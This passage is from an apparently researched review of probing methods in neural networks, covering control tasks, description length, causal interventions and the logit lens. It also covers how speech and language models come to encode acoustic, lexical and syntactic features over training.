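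The peak layer is the least stable of these summaries. In profile A, random error would decide which of the three tied layers scored highest. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little. Choosing the best of many layers also tends to overstate that layer's accuracy, unless researchers choose it using one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another.

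The centre of mass is more stable, but chance accuracy pulls it toward the middle. A flat profile has its centre at 2 even if the probes learned nothing. For profile A, the raw centre is (0.6 + 1.8 + 2.7 + 3.6)/3.8 = 2.29. Subtracting chance leaves weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which moves the centre to 3.7/1.3 = 2.85. The gap between the two profiles' centres grows from 0.26 to 0.65.

Diera and Scherp found centres close to 0.5 for every word relation in every model. Their accuracy profiles were nearly flat, which puts the centre near 0.5 wherever the best layers are. For example, a 32-layer model with an accuracy of 0.65 in the first half of its layers and 0.75 in the second has a centre of 0.52. Subtracting chance from each layer's accuracy, which is 0.2 with five equally common classes, moves the centre only to 0.53. Subtracting the 0.65 that the earliest layers already reach moves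 it to 0.76. A centre near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a network represents a relation in its middle layers.

Relative thresholds can miss gradual increases in accuracy. Jin and colleagues define a "jumping point" as the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's. In the example, this gives layer 1 for A and layer 2 for B. A profile that climbs smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9 over 15 layers has no jumping point, because each layer improves on the last by only about 4%.

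The gain from one layer to the next is often closer to what researchers want to know, because it shows which layers make a property easier to read. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in language models that alternate between two kinds of layer. In the first kind, each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. Layers of the second kind use less compute, because they either look only at recent tokens or compress earlier ones into a summary. The probes had to identify a piece of information hidden in a long text, and almost all the gains came at middle layers of the first kind. The layer with the highest accuracy would not have shown this difference between the two kinds.

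### When the probe learns the task itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself by pairing each real task with a control task that has arbitrary labels. One real task was to tag each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. Its control task gave each distinct word a random tag, which the word kept in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

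Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. At layer 1, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on a control task that tests memorization. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real task.

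Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes at layer 1 identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its tag, and that word identity is harder to read at layer 2. But when the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, their simplest probe was both more accurate and slightly more selective at layer 1.

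Selectivity is based on the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. Random tags depend on word identity, which can be easier to read from some layers than from others. Selectivity is therefore most informative for comparing probes on the same layer. When the layers differ, higher selectivity may only mean that word identity is harder to read from that layer.

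Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any model, at a cost of log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe after each block until they have sent all the labels. The total cost is

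L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i+1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, p_i is the probability that the probe fitted to the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first.

With 45 tags, each label in the first block takes about 5.5 bits to encode. Once the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, a label takes 0.15 bits. The total is small if the probe learns the task from few examples and large if it has to memorize. Voita and Titov applied this measure to word tags in ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word representations before ELMo adds any context.

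| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Description length therefore distinguished the real task from the memorization task, even though accuracy ranked them in the wrong order.

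Description length also ranked the layers more consistently than accuracy did. Accuracy was higher for layer 1 with one random seed for fitting the probe (97.48% against 97.31%), but higher for layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The description length was always clearly shorter for layer 1. In the table, selectivity is instead higher for layer 2 (7.9 against 5.6) because the random tags are harder to learn there. Description length is the better measure of which layer makes the real tags easiest to learn, since it doesn't penalize a layer for keeping word identity readable.

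### Baselines and surface cues

Researchers probe the input embeddings and an untrained copy of the network to find out how much of a score comes from the input or the architecture. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, linear probes on an untrained network reached 96.3% on word tags, 0.3 points below those on ELMo's trained layer 2. Untrained layers still mix each word with its neighbours, which gives the probe some context.

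Voita and Titov ran the same comparison on a task where the probe had to assign one of 19 labels to the relation between two phrases. In "The shaman cured him with herbs", for example, it had to label the relation between "shaman" and "herbs" as that of a user and an instrument. Accuracy was 55.8% at layer 0, about 69% in an untrained network and 77.0% at layer 2 of the trained one. So about 13 of the 21 points gained after layer 0 would have appeared without training the later layers.

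The untrained layers also had nearly identical scores, so training must have caused the differences between the trained ones. Those differences were small for the relation task. Layer 2 had higher accuracy, but which layer had the better description length depended on which of two methods was used to compute it.

Valer and colleagues also shuffled the activations among the sentences, to break their link to the labels, and trained the same probe again. This baseline shows how well the probe can do from the overall frequency of each answer. They calculated how much the model's answers varied too, and so discovered that Gemma's answers about subjectivity were trivial to predict.

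Even when a probe beats these baselines, it may rely on surface cues. A probe for hypernyms could learn that "animal" is usually the more general word in a pair, without comparing it to the other word. Diera and Scherp therefore used no word in both the training and test pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues did the same with the people, films and other subjects in their questions.

Testing on new items doesn't rule out every shortcut, so Diera and Scherp also reversed the order of the words. Swapping "dog" and "animal" turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair, and a probe that detects the direction of the relation should classify it accordingly. Across the three models, accuracy fell by only 0.07–0.09 on hypernyms but by 0.24–0.29 on hyponyms, for instance from 0.89 to 0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B. The layer with the highest accuracy often differed between the two word orders, so testing only one order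 could have been misleading about where the relation is represented.

Changing the sentence around the words had a similar effect on the profile. When Diera and Scherp tested Llama 3.1 8B with a sentence pattern that was not in the probes' training data, average accuracy over all layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, but accuracy at the best layer did not fall. Probes at many layers had evidently depended on the wording, but the relation could still be read from at least one layer in the new sentence. The profile from the familiar sentences alone would have made the relation seem readable at many more layers than it was.

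Controls can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing the position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they had learned something beyond position.

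### Readable information and used information

A probe can pass all these tests and still reveal nothing about how the network produces its output. Residual connections carry activations forward whether or not later layers use them, and a property may be readable only because it correlates with something the network uses. Researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output to find out whether the network uses a property.

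Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by removing the property. If a linear probe reads a two-way property along a direction w, then

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

removes the part of the activations h that lies along w. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until linear probes could no longer predict it. They then let the network continue from the altered activations and measured how much its predictions changed.

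They tested BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and found no correlation between how accurately a probe could predict a property and how much worse BERT's predictions became when that property was removed. The removal may leave a nonlinear trace of the property, and the deleted directions may carry other information too. Even so, the result is strong evidence against using probe accuracy to rank properties by their importance to the network.

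Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting information from them. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output moves toward the first run's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared patching with linear probes at each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes.

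In one test, researchers used an image with two shapes and another with only one of them. They copied the shared shape's activations from the first image into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. Because the shape looked the same in both images, its activations must have carried some information about the total, even though probes at those layers predicted the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' activations were more than 90% accurate, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer.

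Probing and patching also gave different results for the classification token, which the network uses to produce its answer. Probes could predict the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers were still copying information from the shapes into the token, which would overwrite an earlier patch. A patch with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the information is unused, since the network may have another copy of it.

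*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found similar mismatches in larger models. In Chameleon-7B, which was trained on both images and text, a probe along a single direction related to images and text was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but changing the activations along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5. The probe's accuracy at layer 5 was perfect, so the two results were compatible, but the probe alone couldn't have singled out that layer. In another model, BAGEL, readability was concentrated in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

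For relations, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models linearly encode a concept's parent category, and whether changing that encoding changes the words they predict. Probe accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across models and subject areas. Probes on Qwen3 14B were often reasonably accurate, but altering the directions they found only weakly affected the model's predictions.

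The weights of a probe are also a poor guide to which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the input activations of a truth probe into many features and switched some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly for their activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features best aligned with the probe.

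An intervention may measure only the effect on the probe, not on the model's own output. Diera and Scherp inserted features for a relation into the activations of unrelated word pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation by 66–79 percentage points, but they state that they make no claim about the model's output. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) likewise treats probe accuracy only as a measure of how readable a property is.

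Probes and interventions sometimes agree. Qiao and colleagues limited each kind of layer in their models to about the last 2,000 tokens. Predictions on long texts became much worse when they limited the layers where probe accuracy had risen from the layer before, and hardly changed when they limited the others. In these models, the layers with gains in probe accuracy were the ones the network relied on for distant information.

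### When a probe and the logit lens disagree

The logit lens scores each token in the vocabulary by Dh, apart from any normalization, where D is the matrix of the network's output layer and h is a middle layer's activations. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear map, Wh + b, for each relation and compared its result with the rows of D, which amounts to scoring tokens by D(Wh + b). If W left h unchanged and b were zero, the two methods would rank the tokens in the same way. They can disagree when the network stores the answer along directions that W has to map to those of the output layer.

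The lens also depends on what the network is about to write, so it can miss information that a trained probe recovers easily. After the name "Miles Davis", a likely next word is "was", and the lens may show only that. A probe trained on the relation "plays the instrument" can still recover "trumpet" from the same activations. Similarly, the probes for tense recovered the answer to a question that nobody had asked the model at that point.

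Conversely, the lens may show the right token at a layer where the probe fails, because a probe with too little training data can be poorly fitted, while the lens needs no training data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that earlier work, which estimated its maps from a few examples, had reported that the answers' output directions were not linearly encoded. Using more data for each relation and a different training objective, they found that these directions were linearly encoded.

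When the lens shows the right answer at a middle layer, the activations there already favor that output, although later layers can still change it. When a probe can recover the answer but the lens can't, the information is present in a form that the output layer can't use directly. Later layers may convert it into a usable form or may not use it at all, and researchers need an intervention to tell which.

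## Do speech and language models encode surface features before abstract ones?

Speech and language models broadly do encode surface features before abstract ones. In speech models, measures of how well the model encodes raw sound level off within about the first tenth of training, and the encoding of grammar usually develops last. In language models, probes can detect properties that are identifiable from single words before properties that depend on how words combine. Abstraction may not be the reason for this order, because the more abstract properties in these studies usually also depend on longer stretches of speech or text. Researchers have also changed the order in which properties are learned, and the layers that encode them, by changing what a model has to predict.

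### From sound to syntax in six Dutch speech models

Speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from recordings without transcripts. Seven convolutional layers turn the sound wave into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and 12 transformer layers then combine information from across the recording. During training, the model has to identify masked pieces of the recording from the sound around them.

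wav2vec 2.0 picks the right piece from a set that includes wrong pieces of the same recording. HuBERT instead predicts a label for each missing piece, and the labels come from an automatic grouping of similar sounds. In the first round of training, that grouping uses simple acoustic measurements. In the second round, a new HuBERT model starts from random weights and predicts labels derived from the first model's sixth transformer layer.

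In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. They trained two models, with different random seeds, for each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT. They analyzed every layer at every thousandth step up to step 100,000. All the test recordings came from audiobooks read by one man, so differences between voices could not affect the scores.

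The study scored nine levels of structure: acoustics, phones (individual speech sounds), syllable types (such as consonant–vowel), particular syllables, word forms, word meanings, homophones, parts of speech and syntax. It did not use the accuracy of trained classifiers as a score, because earlier work had found accuracy less sensitive to small differences between checkpoints.

For phones, syllables, word forms and parts of speech, they projected the activations onto the directions that best separate the categories and measured how tightly each category clustered. For acoustics and meaning, they checked whether items far apart in the activations were also far apart in acoustic measurements or in the word vectors of a text model. In the homophone test, they checked whether two uses of one word had more similar activations than two different words that sound the same. For syntax, they trained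 a linear map to reproduce the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree.

Any model that processes sound might do fairly well on some of these tests. De Heer Kloots and colleagues therefore also ran the tests on a wav2vec 2.0 model that had trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of non-speech sounds, such as street noise. A score above this baseline indicates that a model learned something from speech in particular.

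Most scores began to rise as soon as training started. In the wav2vec 2.0 model that the paper shows in detail, acoustic scores rose sharply over the first 10,000 steps and then stayed about level. Most of the linguistic scores passed the baseline, a model not trained on speech, at around 10,000 steps, but the part-of-speech score took about 25,000 steps and the syntax score about 50,000. Because the syntax score was no higher than the baseline's until then, its early rise is poor evidence of grammatical learning.

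To compare the levels, de Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each score and marked the step at which the score reached 95% of its maximum. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, the acoustic scores reached this point first, followed by a group of phone, syllable and word scores, and then by parts of speech and syntax. The two seeds of each model gave similar orders. When the researchers continued training to 200,000 steps, only the syntax score improved consistently.

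The layer with the highest probe score for each level emerged between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, about when the scores themselves settled, and then stayed the same. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustics peaked closest to the input, followed by phones and then syllables toward the middle of the network. Word forms, meanings and grammar mostly peaked at layer 7. Grammar developed later in training than word forms, but at the same layer.

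### Pitch, stress and phonemes

The nine levels leave out prosody, the pitch and rhythm of speech. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) included it in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*. They trained probes with one hidden layer on every transformer layer of one HuBERT and one wav2vec 2.0 model as the models learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks. The checkpoints ran from step 100 to step 650,000. HuBERT's first training round took 250,000 steps and its second took 400,000.

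The table shows scores at the best layer. For pitch in hertz, the score is the share of variation that the probe explains. The other scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual cases a probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Property | Early score | Final score, HuBERT | Final score, wav2vec 2.0 | Best final layer (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
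| Pitch in hertz | 0.82 by step 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Pitch high or low for the speaker | 0.74 at step 100 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7, 5 |
| Boundaries between phonemes | 0.65–0.68 at step 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4, 1 |
| Position of the stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 at step 100 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7, 8 |
| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.18 at step 100 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9, 8 |

Probes decoded pitch in hertz most accurately at layer 1 at every checkpoint, and the lower layers had this acoustic profile within a few thousand steps. Accuracy for phoneme identity also peaked at layer 1 at first, but the peak then moved toward the output. In wav2vec 2.0, it settled at layers 7 and 8 by about step 20,000. In HuBERT, it had only reached layer 5 by the end of the first round of training and was at layer 9 in the second.

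The last change in HuBERT's best layer was between two separate networks, because the second round of training starts from new random weights. After 250,000 steps each, the best layer was 5 in the first network and 9 in the second, although the networks differed only in the labels they had to predict. The exact layers are uncertain because the margin at layer 5 was below 0.002 and each network was trained only once. The change is clearer across groups of layers. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, the average phoneme score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 over layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 over layers 1 to 3. A linear probe showed the same shift.

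Tanibata and colleagues conclude that models first learn properties close to the acoustic surface, whether prosodic or phonemic. Probes could detect phoneme boundaries early and phoneme identity late, although both concern phonemes. The evidence for which layers encode these properties is stronger than the evidence for when models learn them. In HuBERT, every class of phoneme rose from an F1 of at most 0.25 at about step 100 to between 0.5 and 0.6 by step 10,000. Much of the phoneme information was therefore present early, even though the phoneme peak formed late.

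Stress doesn't fit the order well either. Tanibata and colleagues count it among the surface cues, but at step 50,000 HuBERT's stress score was 0.75, 57% of the way from its first value to its last, while phoneme identity had already covered 72% of its range. The stress data are also the weakest of the five sets, with less than five minutes of speech from ten people. Without a non-speech baseline, it is hard to tell how much the architecture and the input contribute to the high early scores for pitch and boundaries.

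### Changing what the model has to predict

HuBERT's second round of training suggests that where a model encodes phonemes depends on its training labels. Linguistic information drops sharply in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in those of HuBERT, and researchers had suspected that the form of the prediction task was responsible. To test this, Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, built a version of HuBERT that used wav2vec 2.0's task of choosing the right piece from a set. They trained both this version and the original for two rounds, and measured how strongly the activations at each layer correlated with the identity of phonemes, words and speakers.

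The training round had a large effect, and the task had little. In both first-round models, the correlation with words peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its initial level by the last layer. In both second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and stayed much higher toward the output. Longer training did not explain the difference, since a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 steps, as many as the two rounds together, still resembled the first-round models. A third round of HuBERT raised the correlation with words further and lowered the correlation with speakers in the last layers.

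Huo and Dunbar suggest that the last layers convert the activations into whatever the model has to predict. In the first round, the labels are based on acoustic measurements and don't match words or phonemes, so these layers have to discard some linguistic information. In the second round, the labels come from a middle layer that already reflects phonemes and words, so the last layers can keep that information.

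The labels also affect the order of learning. De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the nine levels developed more in parallel in second-round HuBERT than in the other models. Phones and syllables, the levels best encoded in the layer that supplied the labels, replaced acoustics as the first levels to reach their maximum scores. The order across layers changed too, and meaning and grammar peaked nearer the input than phones, syllables and word forms.

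These results show that networks do not always process surface features before abstract ones. Acoustics may have come first in the other models because a model that predicts acoustic labels has to represent acoustics well from the start.

### Single words before combinations of words

Text models start from tokens, so they don't have to discover words in a continuous signal. In *Probing Across Time*, one of the first large studies of their training, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. Accuracy on linguistic probes, such as those for parts of speech, made 97% of its total improvement within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It learned little of the reasoning tested, and did no better than guessing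 at comparing the sizes of objects.

Liu and colleagues used trained classifiers to test most of the linguistic properties, but they tested facts by having the model fill in a blank, which could be harder for reasons unrelated to the kind of knowledge tested. However, they also tested grammar without a classifier, by checking whether the model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, and in most cases this preference developed just as fast. Their classifiers read a weighted mixture of all layers, so the study doesn't show how accuracy varies from layer to layer.

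In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed BERT through two million training steps with five random seeds. The published checkpoints began at step 20,000, when scores on many tasks were already close to final, so they repeated the early training and saved 29 more checkpoints. Scores on most of the nine tasks rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech and the topic of a text reached 90% of their final values in that period, while those for grammatical dependencies took about 100,000 steps. Scores for sentiment and for whether one sentence follows from another improved again later.

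Their probe also read a mixture of layers, but they reported the centre of mass of the layer weights. Between steps 100 and 1,000, this centre fell into the lower half of the network for every task, then rose until about step 10,000. The tasks shared layers for a long time and moved apart gradually until about step 500,000. Topic ended up in lower layers than sentiment and inference. The well-known account of BERT processing grammar in lower layers and meaning in higher ones therefore describes a late stage of its training.

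Probe accuracy can miss changes that continue during training. In *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, Gjinika, Arici and colleagues probed three small models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. In the 12-layer model, a probe for one kind of grammatical error was 95% accurate after only 512 steps. Gjinika and colleagues also measured compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model divided by the number needed with the probe. Compression was 3.8 at step 512. At the end of training, it ranged from 2.1 to 10 across the layers, even though they all had similar accuracy.

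*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* examines the same problem in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model. It covers 37 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps, and four kinds of contrast between pairs of sentences. The onset steps in the table use a threshold of 0.70 for accuracy averaged over all layers. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

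| Contrast | Example | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

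Moral words have an earlier onset than moral meaning in context, but the four onsets are in exactly the order of the last column, so the difference may reflect only how much of the answer can be inferred from the words alone. The onset for moral meaning in context also varied between 4,000 and 7,000 steps depending on how the sentences were split into training and test sets.

A stricter test separates the two explanations. The contextual sentences came in four constructions. One varied the motive, as in the table, and another varied the target, such as giving bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* trained probes on three constructions and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. In the fully trained model, the probes scored 0.85 on this test and the words-only classifier scored 0.60, so the probes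 relied on something more general than particular words.

During training, accuracy on the unseen construction rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000, passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. Moral meaning in context still became detectable later than moral words, but the gap looks smaller on this test than in the table. Once moral meaning in context had appeared, it was easiest to detect at layers 8 to 10, whereas no particular layers stand out for single moral words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that probes for six kinds of moral content were already well above chance at the first layer of the finished model, although each test used only 8 to 16 examples.

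### Fragility

Accuracy on single moral words barely changed after step 4,000, which leaves most of the 36,000 steps without a signal. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* therefore measures how much random noise a probe can tolerate. For a probe already trained at layer l, it adds noise to the test activations h and finds the critical noise

σ*_l = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6,

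where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The study tried values of σ from 0.1 to 100. A layer is fragile if its critical noise is low.

Two layers can both have 100% probe accuracy but tolerate different amounts of noise. Suppose every test example lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance m from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes an answer only if it pushes the example across the boundary, so accuracy under noise is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy drops to 0.6 when σ is about 4m. If the examples are twice as far from the boundary in one layer as in the other, that layer tolerates twice as much noise.

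In OLMo-2 1B, average accuracy for single moral words was 0.94 at step 4,000 and 0.95 at step 36,000, while average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. At the end, later layers tolerated about 7 times as much noise as earlier ones.

Most of this was an effect of scale. If training multiplies all the activations at a layer by 8, m and the critical noise also grow eightfold, although the classes are no easier to tell apart. Activations in the late layers were about 8 times as large as in the early ones. When the study rescaled every layer to the same size at every checkpoint, the average hardly changed after step 4,000, rising from 13.8 to 15.0, and the gap between late and early layers shrank to a factor of about 2. After this correction, fragility gives little evidence that the moral representation kept developing once accuracy had levelled off.

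Critical noise can still distinguish models that probe accuracy can't. The study further trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. Critical noise was lowest after the repeated statements, at 5.6, compared with 7.4 for the fables and 6.9 for Darwin. The order stayed the same after a correction for scale, but the correction removed about two-thirds of the difference, and the remaining difference between the fables and the repeated statements was barely distinguishable from zero.

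### What changes in larger language models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for each word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (its grammatical form, such as past tense). Probes could already read inflection easily at the earliest checkpoints, and this changed little afterwards. Lemma accuracy was highest early and tended to fall with further training, while the lemma probes' selectivity gradually rose, especially in the middle and later layers.

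Accuracy can fall while selectivity rises if accuracy on the control task falls faster. Suppose lemma accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.80 and control accuracy from 0.88 to 0.70. Selectivity then rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Falling control accuracy means that the probe has more trouble identifying individual word forms. The model may be gradually discarding the exact form of a word and keeping more of what "walk" and "walked" have in common. The effect is small, since lemma selectivity stayed close to zero in the finished models. Lemmas also have many more classes than inflections do.

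*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar development in Pythia-1B. It used crosscoders, networks that break activations down into features and match these across checkpoints, to find the features that mattered most for grammatical judgements. Early checkpoints, after 1 to 4 billion tokens of training, relied on detectors for particular tokens and irregular forms such as "woman". Later checkpoints relied more on general grammatical features. The model's overall performance changed little after 4 billion tokens, so accuracy would have shown almost none of this shift.

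Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, reversed the usual direction of probing. They used 46 features of a short text, such as its length and its share of nouns, to predict the local dimension of its activations. Local dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations of similar texts vary. They tested an early, a middle and a late layer of Pythia-6.9B at five checkpoints and of Apertus-8B at seven.

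Pythia changed most between steps 512 and 8,000, when the share of variation explained by the features at the middle layer rose from 0.20 to 0.48. At step 512, the best predictor at each of the three layers was punctuation or word length. Later, nouns, pronouns and verbs became more important at the middle and late layers, while text length and punctuation stayed prominent at the early layer. Apertus already showed this pattern at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and largely kept it up to 15 trillion tokens.

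The results from both models therefore fit an arrangement that forms early and then persists, but only Pythia has checkpoints early enough to show it forming. The features describe the geometry of the activations, and a probe might not be able to decode them. Proper nouns were the best predictor at the late layer of Apertus, but they are hardly more abstract than common nouns, which were the best predictor at the middle layer.

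Even when a probe's accuracy rises during training, the model may not use what the probe reads. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that accuracy at a fixed middle layer rose over training in Pythia models of several sizes. For Pythia-1.4B, it also counted the questions that the model got wrong although a probe picked the right one of six candidates. These cases grew from 75 to 225 over training, even as the model made fewer errors overall, but some of the increase may come from choosing the best layer separately at each checkpoint. In 147 of the 225 cases, the model gave the right candidate a probability below chance (one in six).

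### Abstraction or timescale?

In most of these studies, the more abstract property also has the longer timescale, meaning that a model must combine information over a longer stretch of speech or text to identify it. For example, a phone lasts a fraction of a second, while a grammatical dependency can span a whole sentence. Properties with longer timescales might take longer to learn whether or not they are abstract. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* notes that the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 are suited to short local patterns such as pitch, and its transformer layers are suited to combining distant context. The transformer layers may need more training before they can combine that context well.

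If timescale determines the order, properties of the same length should develop together, however abstract they are. De Heer Kloots and colleagues found some evidence of this. Word forms, word meanings and grammatical categories all belong to single words, and in two of the three kinds of model they mostly peaked at the same layer. Word meanings and homophones sometimes reached 95% of their maximum before word forms did, the reverse of what we would expect if abstraction determined the order. They conclude that timescale may be the dominant factor, and that syntax may come late because it depends on context beyond the word.

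Both scores for meaning may partly measure form, because homophones can differ slightly in pronunciation and the text model's word vectors may also reflect how words are built from smaller parts. Each 95% mark is relative to that score's own maximum, so a score that never gets very high can still reach its mark early.

Tanibata and colleagues' results, by contrast, seem to show an effect of abstraction at a constant timescale. Pitch in hertz and pitch relative to the speaker are both labels for a single 20-millisecond frame, yet pitch in hertz was easiest to decode at layer 1 and relative pitch in the middle of the network. But labels with the same timescale can require different amounts of context. A model can only judge whether a pitch is high for a speaker if it has some information about that speaker's range, and much of this may come from other parts of the recording. Phoneme identity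 raises the same difficulty, because neighbouring sounds change how a phoneme is pronounced.

In language models, the amount of context a feature requires seems to predict the order of encoding better than the feature's abstractness does. A message's topic is fairly abstract, but a few words usually reveal it, and BERT learned it as early as parts of speech and encoded it in lower layers. In the Pythia models, Gjinika and colleagues found that probes for humour did at least as well as most of their probes for grammar throughout training, and did well even in the lowest third of the layers. However, the serious sentences in that test were mostly news headlines, so a probe could succeed by recognizing their style. Moral meaning in context and inference between sentences, which require the model to combine several words, both developed late.

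None of these comparisons varies abstraction alone. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose testing whether one level depends on another by suppressing word forms during training and checking whether syntax then develops later. Small artificial tasks allow a more direct comparison. Two items can be the same distance apart in every example, so that judging them "same" or "different" always requires the same amount of context. Researchers can then compare how early a network answers correctly for pairs it has seen and for items it has never seen.

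## When does a network pass from memorized examples to an abstract relation?

A network often answers its training examples correctly well before it can apply the underlying relation to new items. The delay can last tens of thousands of training steps, or there may be no delay, and some networks never learn the relation. The outcome depends on the relation, the starting weights, the amount of data and the training method. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly which items the network has seen.

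### Tests on unseen items

Suppose a network has to judge whether two shapes, each drawn from a set of ten, are the same or different. There are 100 ordered pairs, and a network that memorizes the answer to each one scores 100% without learning anything about sameness. Its accuracy on those pairs could rise just as it would if it were learning the relation, so accuracy on trained pairs doesn't show when a network learns the relation.

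Accuracy on new pairs is stronger evidence that a network has learned an abstract relation, but how strong depends on what is new about the pairs. If researchers hold back 20 of the 100 pairs, the network has still seen every shape in them during training. Geiger and colleagues argue that if training and test items overlap at all, the network may have learned a local rule that happens to work on the test. A stricter test uses shapes that never appeared in training, and an even stricter one uses a different kind of item, such as photographs after training on line drawings.

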